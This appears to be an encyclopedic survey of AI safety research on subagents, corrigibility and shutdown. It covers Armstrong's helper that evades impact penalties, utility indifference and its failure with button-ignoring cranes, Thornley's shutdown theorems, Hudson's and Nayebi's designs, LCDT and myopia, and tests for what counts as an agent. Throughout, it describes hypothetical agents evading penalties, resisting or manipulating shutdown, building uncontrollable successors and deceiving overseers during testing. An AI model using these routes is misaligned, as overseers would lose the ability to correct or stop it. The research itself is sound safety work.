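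With many auxiliary functions, the helper has to satisfy many such conditions at once, and Armstrong admits that he has worked out programs only for simple cases. He still expects a capable agent to find a way, since its helper would be capable too. The helper also doesn't have to bring the penalty to zero. Almost anything useful that A did would incur some penalty, so the helper only needs to reduce the total.

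In his most extreme version, a copy of A is built around A, with the original sealed inside. The copy has the same goal and is committed to obeying certain orders that the original will never give. The copy's penalty depends on the original's ability, not its own, so the result is much the same agent with fewer restrictions.

### A boulder will do

Fixing this by adding the helper's ability to the penalty would require a designer to define in advance what counts as a subagent, which is itself a hard problem. The helper may also have no policy that it could change. Armstrong illustrates this by replacing the helper with a boulder that rolls down the short corridor, past the red button. Measuring the boulder's ability to reach the button would mean asking what would happen if it decided to turn south, but its momentum keeps it from turning. A fixed program would constrain a robot in the same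 way, and Armstrong sees no difference between the two that a penalty could use.

The agent doesn't need a second object. If it can lock its own steering so that it can't turn while walking, it can go down the short corridor itself. It passes beside the red button but can't step on it, so its measured ability doesn't rise. Odysseus did the same thing when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens.

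Armstrong concludes that the problem comes from defining a penalty by what the agent could do in the future, because an agent can reduce such a penalty by restricting its own future actions. A helper lets it choose those restrictions very precisely. Every Qᵢ in the formula describes what would happen if the agent dropped its own goal and pursued goal i instead. This hypothetical is harmless for an agent outside its environment, since nothing in the world can depend on whether the agent switches goals, but an embedded agent can build a machine that responds to the switch. Turner thought it plausible that the loophole results from using a model in which the agent isn't embedded.

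### Can the agent afford a helper?

Turner has argued that building a powerful successor should incur a large penalty. If A can't control the successor, the successor will get in the way and reduce A's ability to pursue its other goals. If A can take control of the successor, that ability increases. AUP penalizes both changes. Armstrong replied that A can design a successor that is out of its control but programmed to keep A's ability where it was.

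Another reader asked how A would gain the ability to build a helper. The reader argued that designers would start with a large λ and lower it until the agent did something useful, so the agent should incur a penalty for acquiring that ability. In Armstrong's example, though, the robot starts with the parts beside it. Armstrong answered that the penalty is supposed to stop an agent from turning potential power into actual power. An agent always has the potential to build a helper, and his construction shows that it can do so without incurring the penalty.

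In the grid, A can build the helper without incurring a penalty, but this may not be true elsewhere. If the parts were scattered, collecting them might take A closer to some auxiliary goals and further from others, which would be penalized. But with the baseline of not acting at this step, A incurs no further penalty once the helper is running, so a sufficiently patient agent might accept a considerable penalty to build it.

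### Is the baseline at fault, or the measure?

Krakovna commented on an earlier post in Armstrong's series that he was conflating the choice of baseline with the measure of change. She suspected that the problem came from using inaction at the current step as the baseline, and expected AUP to avoid it if the baseline was never having acted. Armstrong's later results support her suspicion about the baseline but not her expectation about AUP. They include a third measure, his older "twenty billion questions", which checks whether a huge number of facts about the world have changed and makes no reference to anyone's abilities.

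| Measure | Baseline: not acting at this step | Baseline: never having acted |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Helper evades it | Holds |
| Relative reachability | Helper evades it | Holds |
| Attainable utility preservation | Helper evades it | Helper mostly evades it |

The first baseline fails with every measure, because A can make the comparison trivial by doing nothing. With the second baseline, the result depends on the measure. Relative reachability still works because it penalizes only lost options, which a helper can't hide. But it never restricted gains in power, so it doesn't do what AUP was designed to do. Switching to the second baseline also brings back the problem of the agent that rescues the vase and then puts it back on the belt.

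### Measuring power by the agent's own goal

Turner proposed a fix that drops the auxiliary functions and penalizes the agent, A, for becoming better able to pursue its own goal, R. A helper that hides A's gains from this penalty has to hold back progress on R, even though A built it to advance R. Turner also stopped penalizing losses and reward that A collects immediately, so the penalty applies only to gains in future ability.

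Armstrong found a way around this too. Suppose A is about to finish the helper. A programs it to hold A back for one turn and then pursue R if it is finished on time, but to pursue R immediately if A pauses for a turn and finishes it late. A loses one turn either way, so its prospects are the same whether it builds or does nothing at this step, and building incurs no penalty. After that, A does nothing forever. Turner basically agreed, though at first he expected the flaw to come from a fixable design choice, like those behind earlier objections to AUP. He later thought it somewhat more likely than not that there was no clean solution, but added that he hadn't thought very hard about it.

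Krakovna had a different objection to the repair. Suppose an AI in a biology laboratory earns its reward by designing new viruses, and it carelessly lets one escape. The pandemic doesn't make the AI any better at designing viruses, so the penalty doesn't apply to it, but the penalty does apply when the AI reads biology textbooks. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that "pursue R without becoming more able to pursue R" has a definite meaning. Turner answered that a factory manager can tell an employee to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. Shah asked whether the employee would be allowed to repair broken machines, or to reduce defects by switching to a different steel.

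### Later versions of the penalty

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP and names three limitations of the original: designers have to compute the best achievable value for every auxiliary function, they have no principled way to choose λ, and they get no guarantee about how often the agent will do something undesirable. The paper replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the agent is running, which guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The problem of helpers isn't among the three limitations. A limit on a long-run rate also suits repeated small harms better than a decision to build a helper, which might happen only once.

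Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives the agent five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off switch accessible, telling the truth, having low impact and doing its task. It measures impact with a version of AUP based on the agent's beliefs, for settings where the agent can't observe everything. The ranking stops the agent from accepting a larger impact in exchange for more success at its task, but Armstrong's robot never makes that exchange. Its penalty is already so heavy that it would rather walk 28 turns than nine, and it builds the helper because doing so leaves its measured impact at zero. Nayebi's design would rule out the helper only if the belief-based measure counted it as impact or one of the three higher goals forbade it.

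Turner has since added a warning to his work on AUP. He now considers it a mistake to think of a reward function as specifying an agent's goal, because reward mostly shapes the system's internal workings during training. A system trained with an impact penalty may therefore not be trying to minimize the penalty. It would then have no particular reason to build Armstrong's helper, but its designers also couldn't rely on the penalty to keep it from gaining power.

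## A shutdown button and the machines an agent has built

Armstrong's robot stayed within its limit on power but had a helper exceed it. An off switch can fail in much the same way. People may switch off an agent while the machines it built keep working, because nothing connects those machines to the switch.

An agent is corrigible if it cooperates with people who correct, modify or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask at least four things of such an agent:

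- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems. It therefore creates new agents only if they are corrigible too.

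A robot could meet all of these requirements except the last. It could be honest, repair its own button and stop as soon as somebody presses it, and still leave behind a factory full of robots that ignore the button. Corrigibility also has to tile, meaning that each corrigible successor must itself build only corrigible successors.

Most goals give an agent a reason to stay switched on, since it can usually achieve more that way. Designers could add penalties for lying, for blocking the shutdown button and for building agents without buttons. Soares and colleagues reject this approach because the agent would still gain by staying on, and would search for methods that the penalties don't cover. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to resist shutdown.

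### Making an agent indifferent to the button

The model has three steps. The agent acts, people press the button or don't, and the agent sees which and acts again. One utility function, U_N, describes the agent's normal task, and another, U_S, rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into a single function, U. An agent that maximizes U should shut down when somebody presses the button, have no reason to prevent or cause a press, and build only successors that obey the button. Otherwise it should maximize U_N.

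Suppose a construction robot can put up a building worth 100 by U_N, shutting down is worth 10 by U_S, and the button has a 0.4 chance of being pressed. The robot can hide the button, which reduces that chance to 0.01 but subtracts 5 from its utility. The simplest combination of U_N and U_S uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64, and hiding it is worth 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10 − 5, or about 94, so the robot hides it.

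Raising the reward for shutting down to 200 creates the opposite problem. Leaving the button alone is now worth 140, but if the robot can spend 5 to raise the chance of a press to 0.99, doing so is worth about 199. It might do this by behaving so alarmingly that people rush to switch it off. A reward of exactly 100 would remove both incentives, but the right figure changes whenever the robot's prospects change.

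Utility indifference adjusts the figure automatically. If a is the agent's first action, then

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a), if somebody does

f(a) = E(U_N given no press, and a) − E(U_S given a press, and a).

The correction f(a) adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the utility it expects from U_S. If the robot leaves the button alone, f is 100 − 10 = 90, so it expects 100 whether or not anyone presses the button. Hiding the button or getting someone to press it would use up 5 units of utility, leaving the robot with an expected 95 either way, so it leaves the button alone. It also shuts down when somebody presses the button, because its first action has already fixed f and only U_S is left to maximize.

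The formula adapts a technique from Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, which concerns agents that learn their values from people.

### Cranes that ignore the button

Now suppose the robot has to write software for its cranes. Software that stops the cranes when somebody presses the button takes slightly longer to write, which reduces the value of the building from 100 to 99. If the cranes ignore the button, a shutdown is worth −1,000 under U_S.

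| | Cranes ignore the button | Cranes obey the button |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 100 | 99 |
| U_S if somebody presses | −1,000 | 10 |
| Correction f | 1,100 | 89 |
| Total if somebody presses | 100 | 99 |

The robot writes the software that ignores the button. The correction fully offsets any resulting loss in U_S. Soares and colleagues prove that an indifferent agent won't accept any reduction in U_N, however small, to make its successors obey. If making the cranes obedient doesn't reduce U_N, the robot has no preference between the two kinds of software. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but it makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so it takes bad gambles, for example.

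The failure follows from the method's goal, which is that until someone presses the button, an indifferent robot acts exactly like an agent that cares only about the building. That agent would choose the quicker software. A designer who wants obedient cranes has to give up some of U_N and decide how much. Giving up whatever it takes is a poor choice, because the robot might then spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

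Indifference can also give the agent a reason to build something harmful. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected value is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected value of U_N given no press rises to 10, and f gives the agent that amount after tails too, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after every disappointing outcome, so that people press the button.

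Soares and colleagues think a better treatment of counterfactuals may solve the problem of the arm, because the agent is treating a button press as a way to prevent bad luck. They consider the problem of the cranes harder, because the method depends on compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown.

### Caring a little about every possible goal

In *Corrigibility thoughts I*, Armstrong argues that no rule about successors alone can ensure that corrigibility is inherited. He imagines an AI that makes paperclips until its operators change it into one that makes staples. It can buy shares in a paperclip company and either lock them in or keep the right to sell them later and buy a staple company. It could instead hand its investments to a subagent that either cares only about paperclips or will switch to staples when told to. The two kinds of subagent have the same effects as the two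 direct investments, so preserving corrigibility means keeping future choices open in general.

But preferring to keep choices open isn't enough either. Armstrong adds two disastrous plans that each produce slightly more paperclips. Where the table gives two figures, the AI can still choose between them later.

| Plan | Paperclip utility | Staple utility |
|---|---|---|
| Lock in the paperclip shares | 100 | 0 |
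| Stay free to sell them | 100 or 0 | 0 or 100 |
| Destroy the staple company and most of the world | 101 | −1,000,000 |
| A similar disaster that leaves more choice | 101 or 0 | −1,000,000 or −999,000 |

The last plan leaves the widest range of staple outcomes, so an AI that valued flexibility might choose it. If the operators are almost certain to switch the AI to staples, both disasters are far worse than staying free to sell, judged by the goal it will probably end up with. But an AI that gives staples no weight still prefers 101 paperclips to 100. It would reject both disasters if it valued each unit of staple utility at slightly more than a millionth of a unit of paperclip utility.

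Armstrong concludes that an AI must care at least a little about every utility function it might later receive. This conclusion depends on requiring that extra options never reduce expected utility, judged by the goals the AI may come to have. Designers who could remove every disastrous option by hand wouldn't need this requirement. Armstrong also warns that only some of his results are formal and that the boundaries of the model are very unclear. A weight of one millionth is enough in this table, but a plan with more paperclips or a milder disaster would require a larger one. The AI would also have to care about goals its operators haven't thought of yet, and people want to be able to correct an AI largely because they don't know in advance what its goal should be.

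Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto, however, argues in *Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024) that inheritance shouldn't be part of the definition of corrigibility. Building an unstoppable AI would be terrible, but so would steering an asteroid into the Earth, and Hudson would prevent both by making the AI's utility function favour low-impact, easily reversible outcomes. Only not resisting shutdown would then need a special theory, because an ordinary ranking of outcomes can't easily express it.

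The safety of successors therefore depends on a good measure of impact, and Armstrong's robot evaded such measures by building a helper. A reader also asked how an AI could tell from the physical state of the world in 100 years whether it had manipulated somebody in 2032. Hudson conceded that the right tools for low-impact, reversible action don't exist yet.

### Lives of different length

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about why useful agents tend to interfere with their shutdown buttons. Roughly, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. Agents that discriminate finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence the button later. Thornley deals only with the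 agent's own shutdown, but notes that corrigibility also covers the subagents it creates.

The theorems assume that if an agent has no preference between two options, slightly improving one makes the agent prefer it. People don't always behave this way. Someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choose at random after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they like mint better with chips. Thornley proposes training agents to treat runs of different lengths this way. Such an agent chooses at random between them, however good or bad they are, but has preferences between runs of the same length.

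The main theorem says that, with some further conditions on how it chooses under uncertainty, such an agent never pays to shift probability from one length of life to another. In Thornley's example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow an early shutdown or resist it at a cost of one paperclip:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if early | Paperclips if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 3 |
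| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |

Resisting shutdown gives an average of 1.8 paperclips, compared with 1.2 for allowing it, so an ordinary maximizer resists. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip at each length, so the agent allows it. Thornley and several co-authors have trained simple reinforcement learners to choose at random between lengths by reducing their reward for repeatedly choosing the same length.

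These agents are reckless because they ignore the chance of shutdown. An agent that can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2 will steal, even if stealing raises the chance of an early shutdown from 1% to 99% and will probably cost the user $100 afterwards. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing.

That reply is less reassuring if the agent has already built other agents. Thornley argues that an agent will usually create new agents by copying itself, because copying a list of parameters is easy, and the copies will share its attitude to shutdown. Building a capable agent with a different attitude would probably require a training process. The builder would then face its own alignment problem, since the new agent might not do what the builder wants. People could also watch for such projects, and the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide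 them from people who might shut it down.

This argument is plausible for large trained systems, but the theorem doesn't cover it, and it doesn't apply to the cranes. Their software isn't a copy of the robot and is too simple to have goals that could go wrong. Whenever people shut the robot down, cranes with software that ignores the button will have built slightly more by then. If the robot cares only about the building, it chooses that software, just as the indifferent robot did. Thornley's proposal puts few limits on the robot's preferences between lives of equal length, so designers could train it to dislike unstoppable machines, but this dislike would have to cover every such machine it might build.

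### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) first lets the agent refuse any shutdown or change of goal without giving anything up, so the agent has no reason to use resources to prevent one. It then rewards each action according to how well that action would serve the original goal if the agent refused, whether or not it does, and adds a small bonus for accepting.

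Suppose an agent can walk straight to a target, past a tile that may trigger a shutdown, or first make a detour to disable the tile. With made-up values and a bonus of 0.1, the rewards are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Straight there, accept shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |
| Detour, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

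The agent goes straight to the target and accepts a shutdown if one comes. It optimizes only the reward for its present action, so it has no reason to protect its future self. Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't include preserving itself, and that the agent performs as well as before until somebody requests a change. The proof assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions, not to its goal.

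In a small grid world like this one, the trained agents usually behaved as intended, while the alternatives almost never did. In another, where agents picked fruit, the transformation came closest to the intended behaviour, though a large reward for accepting changes also did well. None of the agents in these grid worlds could build another agent. *Corrigibility Transformation* also reports that, in tests on language models that write code, a prompt alone made the models much less likely to hide their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down.

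An earlier version of the paper extends the method to successors. An agent might build a successor that resists correction because nobody will be able to change the successor's goal, or because building it takes fewer resources. To remove the first reason, Hudson gives the agent a veto it can use without penalty over changes to itself and all its descendants. Any change to a descendant then needs the consent of every agent above it in the line. To remove the second, Hudson adds a penalty for every action that creates an agent that resists correction or will build others that do. Hudson proves that the resulting goal is corrigible all the way down the line, and performs as well as the original goal with this second penalty added.

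With a large enough penalty, the construction robot writes the obedient software. But the theorem assumes that designers have a complete list of the actions to penalize. Hudson points out that the more useful a forbidden successor would be, the more the agent gains by finding an unlisted way to build it. The veto system may also be hard to set up. If one agent in the line malfunctions and refuses everything, it can block corrections to all its descendants.

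### Successors that inherit their values

Nayebi's design ranks five goals, with deference to people first and the agent's task last. Its "spawn" action starts a new agent, which must inherit the same five goals in the same order. Successors are therefore corrigible by construction, and the parent never has to choose between obedient successors and ones that need fewer resources.

Nayebi's main theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that an agent will ever act without approval, tell a lie or do something irreversible, if it learns each goal almost correctly and plans almost optimally. However, this limit grows exponentially with the number of rounds, as the losses did in Tětek and colleagues' model of self-modification. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit for 50 rounds is about 100 times the limit for 10. The errors in learning and planning have to be extremely small for the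 limit to be useful for an agent that runs for a long time.

The guarantee also requires the agent to create successors only through the spawn action. Nayebi's examples of ordinary actions include writing, so the construction robot could write its crane software without using the spawn action. The design would then have to rely on its other goals to stop the robot.

An attacker might also overwrite a successor's inherited values. Someone would then have to check whether the altered agent was still corrigible, and Nayebi proves that no program can do this for every agent and environment. For any program, one can build an agent that runs it, behaves perfectly until the program finishes, and then disables its own off switch. Predicting whether this agent will ever misbehave means predicting whether the program will ever finish, which is the halting problem. For the same reason, no program could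 draw up a perfect version of Hudson's list of forbidden actions.

The question is easier to answer if it covers only a fixed number of steps. Nayebi shows that a randomized program can then check the agent in a reasonable time, and that the developer can prove the result without revealing the agent's code or its users' data. But an agent can pass the check and misbehave on the first step after those it covers. A check based on sample runs can also miss a rare failure. If an agent disables its shutdown button in one run in a million, 10,000 runs have only about a 1% chance of catching it.

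### An agent made of two subagents

Another design builds the agent from two internal subagents. The working subagent maximizes U_N and the shutdown subagent maximizes U_S. The agent takes an action only if both agree to it, and otherwise it takes a default action, such as doing nothing.

The working subagent also plans as if nobody will press the button, and the shutdown subagent plans as if somebody will. Both treat the button's state as set from outside, as the causal approach to the five-and-ten problem treats an action, so neither sees any point in trying to influence it. Neither has a reason to build the coin-watching arm either, since each assumes that the arm can't change the button's state.

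The designers argue informally that the two subagents will make a bet, in which the working subagent takes full control if nobody presses the button and the shutdown subagent takes control if somebody does. Each expects to win, so both accept. Before the button's state is known, either can veto an action that would leave it worse off than the default.

This gives the construction robot a reason to write obedient software. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 by U_N and 9 by U_S. Cranes that ignore the button are worth −1,000 by U_S, so the shutdown subagent vetoes them. Under utility indifference, that −1,000 was cancelled and didn't affect the robot's choice. Obedient cranes are worth 99 by U_N and 10 by U_S, both more than doing nothing, so both subagents accept them.

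Readers raised several difficulties. The agent would bet heavily that whether the button gets pressed doesn't depend on whether people want to press it, and would lose money to anyone who knew it does. It would have no incentive to keep the button working or its operators alive. Each subagent might also gain by disabling the other, though the designers assume it can't.

The basic design allows for only one opportunity to press the button. To cover more, the designers add a subagent with a veto for each moment when the button might first be pressed. A reader objected that extending this to many different instructions would require so many subagents that one would almost certainly veto any plan. If 1,000 subagents each had an independent 1% chance of vetoing a plan, about one plan in 23,000 would pass. Another reader replied that subagents for neighbouring moments would want nearly the same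 things, so their vetoes wouldn't be independent.

The greatest difficulty is specifying U_S. If doing nothing scored 11 instead of 9, the shutdown subagent would veto the obedient cranes too, and the robot would never build anything. If U_S misclassified a machine that would keep running after a shutdown as one that would stop, the veto wouldn't prevent the robot from building it. Soares and colleagues, who also take U_S as given, point out that it is hard to say what shutting down means for an agent halfway through a construction project. Stopping every crane at once might endanger people nearby, while taking the building apart safely would keep parts of the robot running for days.

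## Deciding where one agent ends and another begins

Hudson's penalty applies to actions that create agents of a certain kind, and adding a helper's power to an impact penalty requires somebody to say what counts as a helper. A blunter rule might seem to avoid such details: do not create or influence other agents. But this rule needs a test for agents too. Suppose the chess robot with the soldering iron has to obey it, and consider four things it might do:

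- It builds a machine that studies endgames and keeps learning.
- It prints a table of the moves that machine would make and plays from the table.
- It replaces its own evaluation routine, so a different program chooses tomorrow's moves.
- It teams up with the endgame machine, and the pair makes choices that neither could make alone.

Building the machine seems to clearly violate the rule, but if the table is allowed, the robot can get the same moves without breaking it. If the rewritten robot counts as a new agent, the rule forbids self-improvement. If "influence" has its ordinary meaning, the robot isn't even allowed to move a pawn, because the move will influence its opponent's response.

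Armstrong (2015), in *The subagent problem is really hard*, calls the problem of subagents "the core failure of many ideas for AI control". He had already tried to write a test for agents in *Detecting agents and subagents* (2015), and judged the result underspecified rather than easy to cheat, which he thought was a good place to start. *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016) lists four things a designer could rule out:

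- **Their existence.** The AI may have only non-disruptive or undetectable effects on the world.
- **Their creation.** The AI can choose only from a fixed set of outputs, none of which could build an agent.
- **Their influence.** Subagents may exist, but they must not matter much.
- **Their independence.** Subagents must keep the original agent's values, and perhaps shut down when it does.

Restricting the robot to a fixed set of outputs avoids the need to define an agent, but it gives up the broad action space. Forbidding only influential subagents is more practical than forbidding all of them, since the robot could still build a thermostat, but someone would have to decide which effects to attribute to the subagent and which to the robot that built it. *Defining agents*, a page by the research group Dovetail, still lists as a research problem finding a formal criterion for whether a system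 contains an agent and where.

### A decision theory that ignores other agents

In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger (2021) build a version of the rule into how an agent chooses. They wanted an AI that never deceives people. Deception is hard to define, so they looked for a broader property that would rule it out and chose a kind of myopia, or short-sightedness.

An agent using lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) has a causal diagram of the world in which someone or something has marked agents' decisions. To choose, it follows every path from its own decision to another marked decision and cuts the last link. It treats its own later decisions as other agents' decisions. It then gives all those decisions probabilities that don't depend on what it does now.

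Suppose an AI is taking a test before its release:

```
behaviour in the test → payoff now
behaviour in the test → overseer's decision → payoff after release
```

Behaving well is worth 1 to the AI now, and cutting corners is worth 2. Release is worth another 10, and the overseer is much more likely to release an AI that behaves well.

| | Behave well | Cut corners |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff now | 1 | 2 |
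| Real chance of release | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Total by ordinary causal decision theory | 10 | 3 |
| Total by LCDT, with the chance fixed at 0.5 | 6 | 7 |

An AI that follows ordinary causal decision theory behaves well until its release and may then start cutting corners. An LCDT agent assumes that its actions can't affect the overseer's decision, so it cuts corners during the test. The figure of 0.5 makes no difference, because any fixed chance adds the same amount to both options. Hubinger explains in the discussion under the post that LCDT is meant to ensure that an AI misbehaves after release only if it also misbehaves in training, where people can see the fault and correct it. It isn't meant to make the AI well-behaved.

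This greatly limits what an LCDT agent can do. It won't ask a person to open a door, for example, because it doesn't expect the request to change what the person does. Shimi and Hubinger therefore suggest using it to simulate people, preferably an imaginary person who can consult simulated copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. The agent cuts links only when it makes a choice, so the rest of the time it can learn from an accurate model of how people affect each other.

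### Deceiving a person without influencing an agent

LCDT's guarantees fail if agents are marked incorrectly. Shimi and Hubinger describe an AI that models a person in such detail that no single component of the model is an agent. LCDT then has no links to cut, so the AI can deceive the person freely. One reader imagined such an AI concluding that it could never influence an agent, but that certain inputs to a biological neural network produced the results it wanted. Shimi and Hubinger hope that large language models will mark agents by default, because their training texts are full of agents. Another option is to train the AI to copy how people attribute goals, because people tend to see agents where there are none, which is safer than missing real ones.

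Even when agents are marked correctly, an LCDT agent can get around the marks. If a person is about to press button A or button B, the AI can swap the wires, which changes what the person's decision does without influencing the decision itself. One participant in the discussion replied that the AI would have no reason to hide the swap, but the reader who raised the case noted that it would have no reason to reveal it either. LCDT also permits long-term plans that don't work through other agents, such as starting a factory that will run by itself. Someone who wants to control an LCDT agent can also promise it a reward through a simple automatic device, which wouldn't count as an agent.

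Cutting the links can also leave the agent with contradictory beliefs. If it burns a person's kite, it can predict that the fire will destroy the kite, but it has to give the person's next moves the same probabilities as before. It may then be 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that the person is still flying it. Hubinger accepted this because the contradiction appears only while the agent is choosing and doesn't affect what it learns.

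The objection Hubinger took most seriously concerns simulation, which is LCDT's purpose. To imitate people efficiently, the agent has to keep adjusting its simulation of them. If parts of the simulation count as agents, it will assume that its adjustments can't affect those parts, so it will misjudge them. Hubinger thought it would try to simulate people without creating any agents, which might be safer but might also be impossible to do efficiently.

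The reader doubted that this was possible even in principle. If a simulation gives the same answer as a person to every input, a test based on behaviour has to count it as an agent. A test based on parts could classify the simulation as a non-agent because none of its components is an agent, but it would classify a person as a non-agent for the same reason. So a test loose enough for LCDT to work also seems to leave the agent free to manipulate people.

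### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted successors

Before LCDT, Xu and Hubinger (2021) asked in *Open Problems with Myopia* what properties a myopic agent would need. In their test case, pressing a button gives an agent 1 unit of reward in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. They use not pressing as a simple model of deception, because the agent gives up reward now for more later, and they want agents that reliably press the button.

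An agent that cares only about the present episode may still refrain from pressing. The agents in successive episodes reason alike, so each can treat its own choice as evidence about its predecessor's, like a player facing a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. If they all press, each gains 1 from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9, whereas if they all refrain, each gets 0.

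Xu and Hubinger ask for a "dumb" decision theory, under which an agent always defects against copies of itself and never considers whether it is in a simulation. The agent must also never create or become an agent without these limitations. Causal decision theory fails this last requirement because it recommends that an agent modify itself before a predictor like the one in Newcomb's problem examines it. A later commenter on the post argues that current training methods already favour much of what they ask for, but that the last requirement looks hard to guarantee, since an agent that reasons for long enough seems likely to end up guided by long-term values.

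LCDT meets the demand only through indifference. The agent doesn't believe that rewriting its later self would change what that self does, so it sees no point in rewriting it. The property therefore tiles, but the same indifference means the agent doesn't protect itself. One reader suggested that it might delete itself to free up disk space, expecting its later self to carry on as before. Hubinger again answered that this would happen in training.

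The same reader argued that an LCDT agent might create other agents without aiming to. It has no reason to build a far-sighted planner, but it might produce one as a by-product of something else. To avoid this, it would have to care about its effects on other agents, which LCDT stops it from doing.

### A table of options

A theory of agents might start with what they can do and leave aside what they want. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes a situation by a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that gives the world resulting from each combination. This structure, called a Cartesian frame, amounts to a table in which the agent picks the row and the environment picks the column.

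Suppose the robot decides whether to steer a game towards open or closed positions, while the endgame machine decides which kind to study. They win if their choices match and draw otherwise.

| | Machine studies open endgames | Machine studies closed endgames |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot plays an open game** | win | draw |
| **Robot plays a closed game** | draw | win |

In this frame, the robot is the agent and the machine is part of the environment. In another frame for the same situation, the robot and the machine together are a single agent with four options, and the environment has only one. The pair can guarantee a win by picking a matching combination, but the robot can't do so alone.

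Moving the machine's half of each choice from the rows to the columns turns the pair's frame into the robot's. Garrabrant and colleagues call this externalizing, and it makes the robot a subagent of the pair, as a player is of a team. An agent can also produce a subagent by making a commitment, which removes rows but not columns. If the robot promises to play an open game, only the top row remains, and the committed robot is a subagent of the original. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every case of subagency can be broken down into a commitment followed by an externalization.

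These definitions work well for the team and for a later self that has fewer options. They would work badly as the basis for a prohibition, because every agent is a subagent of itself and settling on any plan creates a new subagent. A robot forbidden to create subagents therefore couldn't decide how to play.

The frames also don't distinguish the learning machine from the printed table. We could draw a frame that gives the table a single row, because its moves are fixed, or one with a row for every set of moves that the robot might have printed. We would face the same choice for the machine if its program were deterministic. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that an agent can freely choose among its options, so their theory relates agents to each other once somebody has identified them.

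### Would it act differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. They propose an experiment for finding such systems.

Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

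0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. Now let the experimenters move the cheese, so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to find out. The mouse starts choosing left. It would also switch if they changed the ice so that it usually slipped. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe got wider, so it isn't an agent, however well it blocks the pipe.

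Further experiments identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenters make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, because its position matters to it only as a way of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that labels each variable in a system as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under five assumptions, one of which is that agents always play optimally.

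This test separates the robot's machine from its table. If somebody changes a rule of chess while both are in use, the machine learns to play differently and the table doesn't. But under the present rules they play the same moves, so a ban on agents in this sense would still let the robot get everything it wanted from the machine by using the table. The ban would also allow any other helper whose program has stopped changing. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater is replaced with a cooler. The thermostat doesn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, they count the training of a neural network as an agent, but in general not the finished network. By this reasoning, the table and the robot that printed it together form an agent, but the robot was already an agent without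 the table.

The algorithm can also miscount agents. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a person and a robot assistant have exactly the same goal, and the algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues say this is wrong and hope to fix it. Until they do, if a robot builds a helper with the same goal as its own, the algorithm will count the two as one agent.

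The result also depends on the choice of variables. If a model leaves out a goal, the algorithm labels the goal's direct causes as goals. A common type of learning system has an "actor", which picks actions, and a "critic", which predicts their rewards. Kenton and colleagues find two agents when they model the parts separately and one when they model the system more coarsely, and they consider both descriptions accurate. This is awkward for a rule like LCDT's, because if an agent learns its own model of the world, the model it learns determines how many other agents the rule applies to.

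### Agents made of agents

Perhaps a system can be one agent and several at the same time. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has called for a theory of "hierarchical agency", in which agents consist of other agents, as companies consist of departments and states of citizens. In an edited conversation with the language model Claude, he explains that he wants the whole and its parts to be the same kind of mathematical object. The theory should let them hold different beliefs and have goals about each other, as when a company wants loyal employees. He compares the present situation to the time before game theory, when generals and gamblers each understood something about conflict but nobody had a general mathematical theory of it.

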